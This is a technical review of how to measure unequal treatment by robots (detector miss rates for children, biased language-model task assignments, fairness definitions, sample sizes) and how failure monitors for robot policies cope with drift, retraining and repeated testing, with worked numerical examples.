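| Unequal treatment | Measurement for each group | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot overlooks some people | Share of the people present whom it misses | Tests of pedestrian detectors on photographs |
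| It keeps a different distance from some people | Distance and speed when passing | Analysis of one method's rules |
| It misunderstands some accents | Share of commands that people have to repeat | Reports about voice assistants |
| It serves some people later | Waiting time | Language models choosing a delivery order |
| It gives some people more work | Share of tasks each person receives | Language models choosing a recipient |

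Researchers produced this evidence by testing components, such as the program that finds people in a camera image, or by giving language models a description of a robot's task. None of it comes from robots in service, so it shows what could go wrong in a deployed robot but not how often it does.

### Children in the camera image

The standard measurement for overlooked people is the miss rate:

miss rate = people missed / (people missed + people detected)

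If 100 people cross in front of a robot and its detector finds 80, the miss rate is 20%. The survey by Londoño and colleagues wrongly defines the miss rate as one minus the false-positive rate. If the images also contain 900 regions without a person and the detector reports a person in nine of them, the false-positive rate is 1%, and the survey's formula gives a miss rate of 99%. The survey's formula for the false-negative rate, which should equal the miss rate, divides the 20 missed people by the 900 regions without a person and gives 2.2%.

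*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detectors on photographs of 589 people in urban places. Twenty-seven of them, including the best 24, missed children more often than adults. On average, the 33 detectors missed children 1.3 times as often as adults, a gap of about four percentage points. But only about 41 of the people (7%) were children, so that gap amounts to fewer than two children per detector. The study also tested every detector on the same photographs, so a few children who were hard to see could have affected every result.

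A much larger test supports the finding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on street images recorded from vehicles. Two people labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, leaving out anyone who was mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. Here are four of the eight:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference in points | Ratio |
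|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

Of all eight detectors, CSP has the smallest difference between its miss rates for children and adults, yet it misses about twice as many children as Faster R-CNN does. A company that chose its detector by the size of this gap would end up with robots that miss more children and more adults. Similarly, the most accurate detector in Brandão's study missed children almost twice as often as adults, but still found more children than the next-best detector did. Operators should therefore report each group's miss rate as well as the gap.

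Children are harder to detect partly because they take up fewer pixels, according to Li and colleagues. By day, the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the gap between men and women was significant for six of the eight detectors. Averaged over all images, the gap was 1.2 points, which obscured the larger gap at night.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Hurtado and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors made more errors with darker-skinned pedestrians. Li and colleagues found almost equal miss rates, 30.2% for light-skinned people and 29.7% for dark-skinned people, and the three detectors with a significant difference all missed light-skinned people more often. But their images included only 789 dark-skinned people. With a sample that small and a miss rate of 30%, the gap between groups would have to be about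 3.6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so smaller biases in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

A robot that misses a person in one image may still avoid hitting them. Brandão points out that a car sees the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, and that most driverless cars also use laser sensors. If misses were independent, Faster R-CNN would overlook a child in five images in a row only 0.12% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because successive images are nearly the same. For a robot in service, a more useful measurement would be the share of people it still had not detected when they were, say, two metres away.

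### Who gets the work?

Some robots use a large language model to decide what to do, and the model may treat people differently based on information about them. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) measured discrimination by language models on robot tasks that included keeping a distance from people, choosing facial expressions, carrying out rescues and helping at home. It also cites an earlier test in which an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as human less often than images of other people.

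In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 to choose where a robot should deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave. The models received a map of a real building and the profiles of two human-resources staff, whose offices were equally far away. Tom was 25 and Asian, and Mary was 55 and American. Over 100 runs, the models kept choosing Mary, whatever the type of leave, which gave all the work to one person even though any single choice might be defensible.

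The experiment can't show why, because name, age, gender and nationality all changed together. The prompt also contained a sample answer that selected the second person, Mary, and the models may have copied it. Swapping the two profiles, and then the sample answer, would separate these explanations.

In a second experiment, the models chose whether a person with a record of many complaints or a person with few should receive a parcel first. Each model consistently favoured one person, but o1 made the opposite choice from the two GPT-4o models. At least one model must therefore have departed from the sample answer in that prompt. This suggests that replacing only a robot's language model could reverse who waits longer.

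All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. An operator would have to repeat the test with the model its robots use, and again after each change of model.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, randomising personal details before the model sees them. Suppose everyone is either 25 or 55, and a robot gives a chore only to people whose profile lists their age as 55. Without a filter, 55-year-olds always get the chore and 25-year-olds never do. If a filter passes on the true age 70% of the time and the other age 30% of the time, a 55-year-old gets the chore 70% of the time and a 25-year-old 30%, a ratio of 2.3. If it passes on the true age 50% of the time, the ratio is 1. In the experiments, more randomness led to more even choices. But the filter also hides details that the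 robot may need, such as a disability, and it was applied to written profiles, so a home robot's camera would still show the model who was in the room.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

Imagine a guide robot in a shopping mall that offers help to visitors. Researchers use several definitions of fairness, which here would mean:

- Demographic parity: the robot offers help to the same share of each group, or P(offer | group A) = P(offer | group B).
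- Equal opportunity: among the people who need help, the robot offers it to the same share of each group, or P(offer | A, needs help) = P(offer | B, needs help).
- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and the robot also makes unneeded offers to the same share of each group's other members.

The survey by Londoño and colleagues blurs the first two by describing demographic parity as equal true-positive rates, which is equal opportunity.

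These definitions conflict when the groups differ in how many people need help. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger visitors pass the robot. It offers help to 90% of those who need it and 10% of those who don't, regardless of age.

| | Older visitors | Younger visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Need help | 40 | 10 |
| Offers to people who need help | 36 | 9 |
| Offers to people who don't | 6 | 9 |
| All offers | 42 | 18 |
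| Share of offers that were needed | 86% | 50% |

The robot satisfies equalised odds, but it fails demographic parity because it makes 42 offers of help to older people and 18 to younger people. Even a robot that offered help only to everyone who needed it would fail demographic parity, with 40 offers to older people and 10 to younger people. To make 25 offers to each group, it would have to ignore at least 15 older people who need help and bother at least 15 younger people who don't.

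The last row shows another conflict. If a share *p* of a group needs help, and the robot makes offers to a share *t* of those people and a share *f* of the others, then

share of offers that were needed = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same for both groups, so a difference in *p* changes the result unless the robot never makes an unneeded offer. Better engineering can reduce *f*, but as long as the robot makes some unneeded offers, changing its settings can't remove the conflict.

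In pedestrian detection, the robot should detect everyone present, so demographic parity and equal opportunity give identical values, as Li and colleagues note. For the guide robot, equal opportunity seems the better choice, since its job is to help people who need it. Demographic parity suits the delivery to Tom and Mary if both can do the work equally well.

Londoño and colleagues also mention a common tolerance that accepts a difference between groups if the lower group's rate is at least 80% of the higher group's. This can be far too lenient for robots. A robot that succeeds with 95% of one group and 76% of another just meets this threshold, although it fails with people in the second group almost five times as often.

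### How many encounters does it take?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its encounters with most people but in only 92% of those with wheelchair users, who make up 5% of encounters. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the operator needs *n* encounters with wheelchair users, where

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.92 × 0.08 + (5/95) × 0.95 × 0.05] / 0.03² ≈ 664

Since only one encounter in 20 involves a wheelchair user, that takes about 13,300 encounters in all. Pooling the two groups to estimate the variability lowers the total to about 10,200. The table uses the stricter calculation, without pooling.

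| Success with the small group | Encounters with the small group | Encounters in all |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4,620 | 92,500 |
| 92% | 664 | 13,300 |
| 90% | 290 | 5,800 |
| 85% | 102 | 2,000 |

A robot that meets 20 people a day would need almost two years to reveal the three-point gap, and a fleet of 100 such robots would need about a week. More encounters with the majority hardly help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small group. If the company recruited equal numbers of testers from both groups, about 2,100 encounters would be enough.

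The calculation assumes independent encounters, but a home robot meets the same few people every day. If each wheelchair user contributes ten encounters and the outcomes for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of encounters rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. If all 664 encounters are with the same wheelchair user, they don't show how the robot treats wheelchair users in general.

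Comparing more groups also increases the risk of false findings. An operator that makes 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect one false finding on average, even if the robot treats everyone equally. A stricter level makes false findings less likely but requires even more encounters.

### Watching for unfairness over time

A robot that was fair at release can become unfair as its policy or its users change. General drift tests could check each group's results separately, but researchers have also proposed methods specifically for fairness.

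In Hurtado and colleagues' relearning scheme, a clustering program groups similar behaviour in the robot's movement log without using anyone's age or gender. The scheme then measures how strongly each cluster is linked to a protected characteristic. If the link exceeds a threshold, the robot receives a lower training reward and learns a new policy that avoids the penalty.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded passes involve wheelchair users, and the program finds a cluster of 120 very slow passes, 30 of which involve wheelchair users. Wheelchair users then make up 25% of the cluster but only 5% of all passes. The clustering doesn't show whether this difference is unfair. Hurtado and colleagues consider it acceptable for a robot to slow down near older people, but not to change its speed based on race. Someone has to make this judgement before the penalty applies, or the robot could unlearn a sensible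 precaution.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, describe a monitor that updates its estimate of the gap between two groups after every event. It is designed for averages that keep changing, provided the monitor can work out how much each event changes them. For each group, the estimate of the current average is

(1/*t*) Σ over *s* of [*x*(*s*) − *D*(*s*)] + *D*(*t*)

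where *x*(*s*) is observation *s*, *t* is the number of observations so far, and *D*(*s*) is the total known change before observation *s*. Suppose a robot takes 10, 14 and 12 seconds to respond to three wheelchair users. Between these encounters, the operator adds two precautions that are known to cost 2 seconds and 1 second. Removing the changes gives 10, 12 and 9 seconds, an average of 10.3. Adding back the 3 seconds gives a current average of 13.3 seconds, whereas the plain average is 12.

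The monitor also gives an error bound. For yes-or-no outcomes with a known rate of change, the estimate for one group is off by more than

√[ln(2/*δ*) / (2*t*)]

with a probability of at most *δ*. With the 13,300 encounters above and 95% confidence overall, this allows an error of 5.7 points for wheelchair users and 1.3 for everyone else. The estimated gap could be off by seven points, so the monitor could not confirm a gap of three. Henzinger and colleagues note that tighter bounds are possible. Their guarantee also applies to each moment separately, so unlike the betting tests described earlier, it doesn't cover an operator that checks every day.

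The monitor was tested on simulated bank loans and on a simulated system that divides its attention between places. In the loan simulation, a policy designed to give eligible people in both groups equal chances of a loan led to a larger gap in credit scores over time than a policy that maximised the bank's reward. This is a good reason to keep measuring results, even when a policy is designed to give groups equal chances.

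Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, compare the whole range of a model's outputs between groups. Their measure sorts each group's values, divides them into equal bins and subtracts the averages bin by bin. Here it is applied to invented passing distances:

| | Closest half | Widest half | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 m | 1.05 m | 1.35 m | 1.2 m |
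| Children: 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 m | 0.80 m | 1.60 m | 1.2 m |
| Difference | 0.25 m | −0.25 m | 0 m |

The overall averages are equal, but the robot sometimes passes children much more closely. The measure can be computed without outcome labels, which are hard to obtain for robots, but without them it doesn't show whether a difference is justified or unfair.

Ghosh and colleagues tested FairCanary on invented salary predictions for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day they introduced a bug that erased women's postgraduate degrees. The average gap went from $156 in women's favour to $8,677 against them, and returned to its usual range after they removed the bug. A check based on the 80% tolerance detected the problem at only one of three salary cut-offs. The test used a single bin, so it compared only averages and did not show the benefit of looking at the whole range.

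| Method | Needs group labels | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering and relearning | Yes, to link a cluster to a group | Imagined case studies |
| Monitor of Henzinger and colleagues | Yes | Simulated loans and attention |
| FairCanary | Yes | Invented salary data |

None of these tests involved a robot. The calculations need little computing time; the loan monitor took about three millionths of a second per update. For a robot operator, getting the data is harder than running the calculations.

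### Who belongs to which group?

All these measurements require the operator to know who belongs to which group, and Hurtado and colleagues acknowledge that this information is rarely available. If age and gender are left out of the data, a policy can still infer them from other features and treat groups differently, but the operator cannot measure the difference.

Collecting the labels threatens privacy, especially in a home, where a record of someone's disability or ethnicity is stored with video of their daily life. Ghosh and colleagues quote the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which would allow providers to process such sensitive data to monitor high-risk systems for bias, but legal permission would not protect the family if the data leaked.

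The operator could have a program guess the labels from camera images, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose the program recognises 90% of the people in a group that makes up 5% of encounters, and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to it. More than half of the people it assigns to the group don't belong there. A true gap of three points then appears as 1.4 points, and detecting it takes about 27,000 encounters instead of 13,300. Guessing also puts people in categories they may not accept. Brandão assigned each person one of two genders by appearance and warned that doing so could be harmful.

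This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to how well the robot performs, which is unlikely. A detector that overlooks a child can't label the child's age either, so the miss wouldn't appear in the robot's own log. Li and colleagues could count misses only because human annotators had marked everyone in the images.

A recruited panel would avoid much of this. Volunteers could state their group and agree to be filmed while they use the robot, and the company could invite enough people from small groups. Panel tests are less realistic than daily use, and the company would have to repeat them after updates. For customers who agree to share their details, the operator could keep the group labels in a separate file that the robot's policy cannot access.

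### People who stay away

Even perfect labels cover only people who use the robot. Henzinger and colleagues cite a report that voice assistants served native English speakers considerably better than non-native ones. They warn that if dissatisfied speakers stop using the assistants, an even larger share of the remaining data will come from native speakers, and later training can make the bias worse. The same could happen with a robot that takes spoken commands.

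A robot can also look fairer when the people it understands worst stop using it. Suppose a robot understands 95% of commands from native speakers. Among 100 non-native speakers, it understands 95% of commands from the 50 with mild accents and 65% from the 50 with strong accents. If everyone speaks to it equally often, the average for non-native speakers is 80%. If the 50 people with strong accents stop using the robot, that average rises to 95% and the measured gap disappears, although the robot has not improved.

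Hurtado and colleagues describe a similar risk for someone with limited mobility who stops using a guide robot because it moves too fast. Others may never approach the robot. An operator could look for these missing users by comparing the people who use the robot with the people who live in the home or visit the mall, and by asking those who stopped using it why.

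## Can a failure monitor keep up with a changing robot?

Developers usually train a failure monitor before release and don't update it afterward, even though the kitchen, the gripper pads and the policy keep changing. Adjusting the monitor's threshold can correct for a change that raises or lowers all the scores together, but not for one that reorders them. Here are the peak scores of five invented dishwasher episodes in October, with two versions of how similar episodes might score in December.

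| Outcome | October | December, shifted | December, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Success | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Success | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Failure | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Failure | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In October, a threshold of 0.55 separates the failures from the successes. After the shift, the same threshold causes one false alarm, which raising it to 0.75 fixes. After the scrambling, the failure scores higher in only three of the six pairs of a failure and a success, an AUROC of 0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch both failures also stops two of the three successes.

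Jadhav and colleagues measured this decay on recorded runs of real robot arms. Their frozen monitor averaged an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained on, and 0.536 after the arm switched to another task or policy version. Even 0.62 is low, probably because the monitor had learned from only ten runs. For π0, one of the four VLAs, the monitor ranked failures as badly before the switch as after it, so being out of date doesn't explain all of the monitor's weak scores.

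### Refitting one layer after each episode

Their remedy, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), keeps most of the monitor fixed and refits its last layer after each episode. In the simulated tests, the team first trained a small neural network on 140 episodes under normal conditions and used 60 more to set the initial threshold. Each time the VLA predicts an action chunk, the network turns the VLA's internal features into 128 numbers. SFF adds a constant and the fraction of the time limit elapsed to form a list *z* of 130 numbers. The risk score is the weighted sum *θ* · *z*, and only the 130 weights in *θ* change after release.

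After episode *e*, SFF chooses the weights that minimise

Σ over episodes *k* of { *ρ*^(*e* − *k*) × mean over predictions in *k* of [*y*(*k*) − *θ* · *z*]² } + *a* |*θ* − *θ*₀|²

plus a tiny term that keeps the arithmetic stable. Here *y*(*k*) is 1 if episode *k* failed and 0 if it succeeded, and *θ*₀ holds the original weights. Taking the mean stops long failing episodes from counting more than short successful ones. With *ρ* = 0.999, an episode from 100 episodes ago still counts 90% as much as the latest.

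The last term anchors the weights to the original ones. If *z* is a single number that always equals 1, the original weight is 0.2, *a* = 10 and we ignore the fading, then the best weight after *e* episodes with *f* failures is (*f* + 10 × 0.2) / (*e* + 10). This weight is 0.4 after ten episodes with six failures, and 0.56 after 90 episodes with 54. In this simple case the anchor counts as much as ten earlier episodes, so a few odd outcomes cannot override the original monitor.

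SFF solves the equation exactly from running sums, so it doesn't need to store old episodes. Each prediction takes about two milliseconds on one core of a small onboard computer.

The alarm threshold *τ* moves only after successful episodes:

new *τ* = *τ* + *η* (err − *α*)

where err is again 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. This is adaptive conformal inference applied directly to the threshold. The team used *α* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.05. Suppose *τ* is 0.600 and a successful episode peaks at 0.65. That is a false alarm, so *τ* rises by 0.05 × 0.9 to 0.645. The next episode fails with a peak of 0.90, and *τ* stays where it is. Then a success peaks at 0.30, and *τ* falls by 0.005 to 0.640. The long-run bound is about the same as for the earlier rule, within roughly two percentage points of the target after 1,000 successes.

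Leaving out the failures matters because a rule that moved the threshold after every episode would aim for alarms in 10% of all episodes, even if 40% of them failed. In simulation, this rule lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 94% to 29%.

### Results on simulated and recorded robots

Jadhav and colleagues designed SFF on one group of simulated tasks and then tested it once on each of five others. They fixed the comparisons in this table before seeing the results. Light, objects, camera position and wear changed without notice, and the AUROC covers episodes 21 to 60 after each change. Detect-and-reset, a competing method, refits the whole monitor on recent episodes when a drift test signals a change.

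| Simulated test | Frozen monitor | SFF | Detect-and-reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks (main test) | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| Ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.672 |
| LIBERO-Plus changes | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.759 |
| Design tasks, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.671 |
| Design tasks, VLA fine-tuned by the team | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.632 |

SFF beat the frozen monitor on four of the five tests, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. On the main test it met the criterion set in advance (*p* = 0.026), although the 95% interval just reaches zero. Three of the tests reuse the tasks on which the team designed SFF. A version that started from the warm-up episodes instead of the anchor scored slightly higher on four of the five. The simulations therefore support refitting the last layer but provide little evidence that the anchor helps.

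The gains were larger on 434 recorded runs of a real arm, the SO-101. Ten runs of one task were used for training and five more for calibration. The recordings then continued with that task before switching to another without warning.

| VLA | Runs | Frozen monitor | Full reset at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
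| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| All four | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The team committed to the comparison between SFF and the frozen monitor before seeing the results for π0.5, π0 and MolmoAct 2. For SmolVLA, it filed the plan about two hours after opening the first result. The SmolVLA figure above comes from a later rerun that gave SFF the same inputs as the other monitors. The bottom row and the comparison with a full reset are also exploratory, because the team planned them after it knew the main results.

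Even after refitting, SFF ranks a failed run and a successful one in the wrong order about a third of the time. It also takes time to improve: in another exploratory analysis, SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. A household that runs its dishwasher robot once a day would wait about three weeks for that improvement.

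### Where refitting falls short

SFF has not yet monitored a live robot. For the real-arm test, the team fed each recording back through its VLA to recompute the features. Only the task or policy version changed in those recordings, so the test did not cover dimmer light or worn pads on real hardware. A company also usually knows when it installs a new policy and could reset the monitor that day. SFF's lead shrinks to 0.044 against a monitor that is reset this way.

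Refitting makes the monitor worse while nothing changes. On the first real task, before any switch, SFF averaged 0.56, the frozen monitor 0.62 and SAFE's probe 0.68. In simulation, SFF also did worse than the frozen monitor on four of the five tests before the first change. A frozen monitor would work better for a robot in a stable kitchen, but the operator cannot know in advance that the kitchen will stay stable.

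In simulation, the overall false-alarm rate was 8% to 9%, close to the 10% target. When the light and the objects changed together, it rose to between 19% and 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for the frozen monitor with the same threshold rule. There is no false-alarm rate for the real runs, because five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold.

The team also tuned most of its simulated changes so that about 40% of episodes failed. A good commercial robot would give SFF far fewer failures to learn from.

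SFF also depends on correct outcome labels. In exploratory simulations, flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the AUROC on all five tests. Refitting had helped on four of those tests, and on two of the four, the flipped labels more than erased the gain. Late labels did little harm in simulation. On the real runs, where outcomes were scarce, losing half of them lowered the AUROC by 0.060, about half of SFF's lead over the frozen monitor.

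These tests used wrong labels only for the score and correct labels for the threshold. Wrong labels could harm the threshold more. For example, if 400 of 1,000 episodes fail, a judge that is right 77% of the time would label 92 failures and 462 successes as successes. If the monitor catches 90% of failures and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's scores, 83 of these 554 supposed successes would set off an alarm. That is 15%, which is above the target even if no real success sets off an alarm. The rule would then raise the threshold until the monitor caught at most 60% of failures. At a failure rate of 5%, the same judge would barely change the threshold.

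Stopping the robot after an alarm also hides whether the episode would have failed. In simulation, SFF still worked when a random half of its alarms stopped the episode. But an operator would rarely ignore the other half, and if every alarm stopped the robot, SFF could learn only from episodes in which it raised no alarm.

### Why starting again can be worse

Detect-and-reset scored below the frozen monitor on every simulated test, partly because it detected changes late. On the design tasks, its drift test fired a median of 17 episodes after the change. Even when the team revealed the exact moment of each change in two simulated tests, a full reset still scored 0.691 and 0.684, below the frozen monitor's 0.705 and 0.719.

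Resetting a monitor discards earlier training that still applies. A dropped plate looks much the same under a yellow lamp, so a monitor trained on 140 daylight episodes may detect one better than a monitor trained on a handful of lamplit episodes. On the real arms, the task and the policy's weights changed together, so much less of the earlier training applied, and a full reset beat the frozen monitor. Resetting therefore makes more sense after a major policy update than after a change of lighting.

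### Training for changes in advance

Developers can also prepare a frozen monitor for changes they expect. *SAFECAST* adds objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, reruns the policy, and uses the new episodes to train a SAFE probe and set its threshold. The paper reports F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real arm running π0, the method raised average F1 over nine threshold settings from 0.41 to 0.54. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

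The result for π0 is weaker than it looks because most of the test episodes failed, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. In the same study, a probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real episodes did better than one trained only on the small real dataset, which would make preparation easier. The paper's stated limitations are that changes outside the prepared set may still degrade the monitor and that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee.

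*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) first identifies the kind of change and then estimates the risk of failure. One classifier uses the first image and the instruction to detect whether anything has changed, and another picks one of seven types of change, such as camera, lighting or layout. For changed inputs, a third model estimates the risk from the type and the robot's movements and internal features so far. In 1,400 simulated episodes with OpenVLA, VLA-Scope identified the type correctly 91% of the time, and its risk estimate reached an AUROC of 0.69 after ten actions and 0.85 after 60.

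Knowing the type of change helps because some changes cause failure more often than others. OpenVLA failed in 78% of episodes with a moved camera but in 28% with a changed layout. However, the first classifier missed 216 of the 1,400 changed inputs, and 45 of those episodes ended in failure without receiving a risk score. The system also identifies the type of change only at the start of an episode, so it would not detect a lamp that someone switches on halfway through. Only 13% of successful episodes were above the alarm threshold at the 60th action, but 51% had crossed it at some point by then. If each crossing stopped the robot, about half of the successful episodes would end early.

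### When the score changes, the threshold must follow

Each time a monitor changes how it computes its score, its threshold can become wrong. Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026) call the resulting error "coverage shock". Their method, *AdaptNC*, draws a region around a predicted position that should contain the true position 90% of the time. Other adaptive methods only enlarge or shrink this region, while AdaptNC also changes its shape, for example when a steady wind pushes a drone to one side. After each change of shape, it rescores recent observations and recalculates the threshold from them.

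In a test with a multirotor drone whose motors slowly degraded, AdaptNC's regions contained the true position 92.5% of the time. Without the recalculation, the figure fell to 80.1%. A method that adapted only the threshold reached 87.4%, but its regions were eleven times as large.

These regions predict the drone's position rather than failures. The true position is known moments after each prediction, so the method gets thousands of correct labels without human help, whereas a failure monitor gets one label per episode. SFF also keeps no old episodes, so it can't repeat the recalculation. In simulation, the recalculation seemed unnecessary, since the false-alarm rate was 10% to 12% in the first 20 episodes after a change. SFF's weights move slowly, which probably limits the disruption from a change.

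### Learning from interventions between rounds

Several research teams retrain the monitor together with the policy, in rounds. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which predicts the next few moments of an episode. A failure classifier checks these predictions for situations like those in which people previously took over, and a novelty detector checks them for unfamiliar ones. After each round, the team labels the seconds before every intervention as failure and retrains the classifier on them. The novelty detector then treats the round's scenes as familiar too, and becomes less strict on tasks where people intervened less.

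Over three rounds, the robots' success rate without human help rose by 13% on 12 simulated tasks and 45% on 10 real ones. Their success rate with help stayed above 95%. Five people supplied all the interventions, so the monitor learned what those five considered risky.

ARMADA, a system by Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), watches several robots at once and calls a person when one goes wrong. Its monitor, FLOAT, aligns the episode so far with every training demonstration and uses the distance to the closest one as its score. FLOAT measures this distance in the policy's features, which change with each retraining, so the team ran 30 episodes per round to set a new threshold. On four real tasks, FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95%, although it was 80% for hanging a mug in a separate comparison. After two retrainings, the policy's success rate had risen by 26 percentage points and the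 intervention rate had fallen by 23.

At one episode a day, a home robot would need a month to collect those 30 episodes, and it would have no properly calibrated monitor in the meantime. A company could calibrate on its own test robots instead, but the threshold might not suit its customers' kitchens.

### A policy that learns from its own deployment

Retraining is becoming a routine part of deployment. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports using pooled attempts and human corrections from a fleet of 16 two-armed robots to improve a shared policy, which reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports training with fleets of up to 96 robots without additional expert corrections.

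For a monitor that uses the policy's features, every such update is a change like the switches in the SFF test. If one home's monitor needs about 20 episodes to catch up and the policy changes every two weeks, the monitor never catches up. A fleet of 100 robots produces 20 outcomes in a few hours, but a monitor trained on all of them learns what failure looks like on average rather than in the one kitchen where the camera was knocked. A better policy also fails less often, so the monitor has fewer failures to learn from, and those that remain may be harder to recognise.

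Sometimes the same network both monitors a policy and helps train it. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a value function, a network that estimates from camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. A sudden rise in the estimate indicates a mistake, so the network can detect failures. Its estimates also guide the policy's training. If the estimate falls from 60 steps to 45 while the robot takes ten, the robot has made five more steps of progress than expected, and training makes the policy favour such actions. After each round of deployment, the team retrains the value function on the new episodes, then uses its estimates to retrain the policy. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved failures.

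Training can teach the policy to repeat errors in the value function. For example, the value function might score a plate leaning on the prongs as if it were standing in its slot. Training then rewards leaning plates, the robot produces more of them, and the same network, used as a monitor, doesn't flag them. The outcome labels for each episode can correct this, but only if whoever supplies them notices the leaning plates.

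Learning from interventions can also give the policy and its monitor the same blind spot. After the first round of Sirius-Fleet, people watched only when the monitor alerted them. If it missed a failure, nobody intervened, and the episode entered the training data as ordinary robot behaviour. The policy could then learn to repeat the failure, and the novelty detector could come to treat the scene as familiar. Fewer interventions on that task would also make the detector less strict, whether the robot had improved or the monitor had stopped alerting people.

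ARMADA's remaining failures suggest a third way a monitor could miss failures. After retraining, the policy still misjudged how a mug was rotated and how deeply the gripper held a cup, which the team attributes to perception problems that corrections cannot fully fix. FLOAT, the monitor, relies on features from that same perception. If those features don't distinguish a good grip from a bad one, FLOAT can't detect the bad grip until the cup falls.

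An operator can limit these shared errors by setting aside some of the randomly sampled episodes that people label and never training the policy or the monitor on them. A second monitor could also use a signal that the policy doesn't, such as the force at the wrist, which changes when a cup slips even if the image does not.

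## What can repeated evaluation of a changing policy prove?

An operator that tests its robots every week will eventually detect a decline that hasn't happened. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests are independent and the robots' performance doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. If the operator instead tests each week's episodes together with all the earlier ones, the results are correlated because the tests share data. The chance of a false alarm in the first year then falls to about a third, but it keeps rising for as long as the testing continues.

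Developers make the same mistake when they run a few more trials because a comparison of two policies was inconclusive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues call this inadvertent p-hacking in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). In their simulations, a standard test repeated after every trial exceeded its stated error rate.

### What it costs to look every week

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 52 tests, each test is allowed about a 0.1% chance instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%. The stricter test needs about 2.2 times as many episodes to detect the same change equally reliably. The 52 tests use up the whole 5%, so a second year of tests needs a new allowance.

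A confidence sequence has no such limit. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one moment chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each episode, and there is a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true failure rate. The operator can therefore look at any time and stop at any time, as with the martingale tests described earlier. For large numbers of episodes, one standard version is

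estimate ± *s* √{ (2/*n*) (1 + *m*/*n*) ln[ √(1 + *n*/*m*) / 0.05 ] }

where *n* is the number of episodes, *s* is the standard deviation of a single outcome, and *m* sets where the interval is most efficient. Here are the margins for a failure rate of 5%, with *m* = 125:

| Episodes | Ordinary interval, one look | Confidence sequence, unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 4.3 points | ± 8.4 points |
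| 1,000 | ± 1.4 points | ± 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.4 points | ± 0.7 points |

At 1,000 episodes, matching the ordinary margin would take about 2.4 times as much data. A household that runs its robot once a day would need more than six years to collect that much, instead of about three.

### How far back should the data go?

These intervals assume that the failure rate stays the same. If it changes, the operator has to decide which episodes still count. Using only the most recent episodes keeps the data relevant to the robot's current condition but leaves a small sample. Adding older episodes makes the sample larger, but some may have been recorded under different conditions, such as in summer or when the gripper pads were new.

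Suppose ten homes together produce 300 episodes a month, and the failure rate has risen by one percentage point a month to 10% today. The operator estimates today's rate by averaging over a recent window. The combined error below, in percentage points, is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

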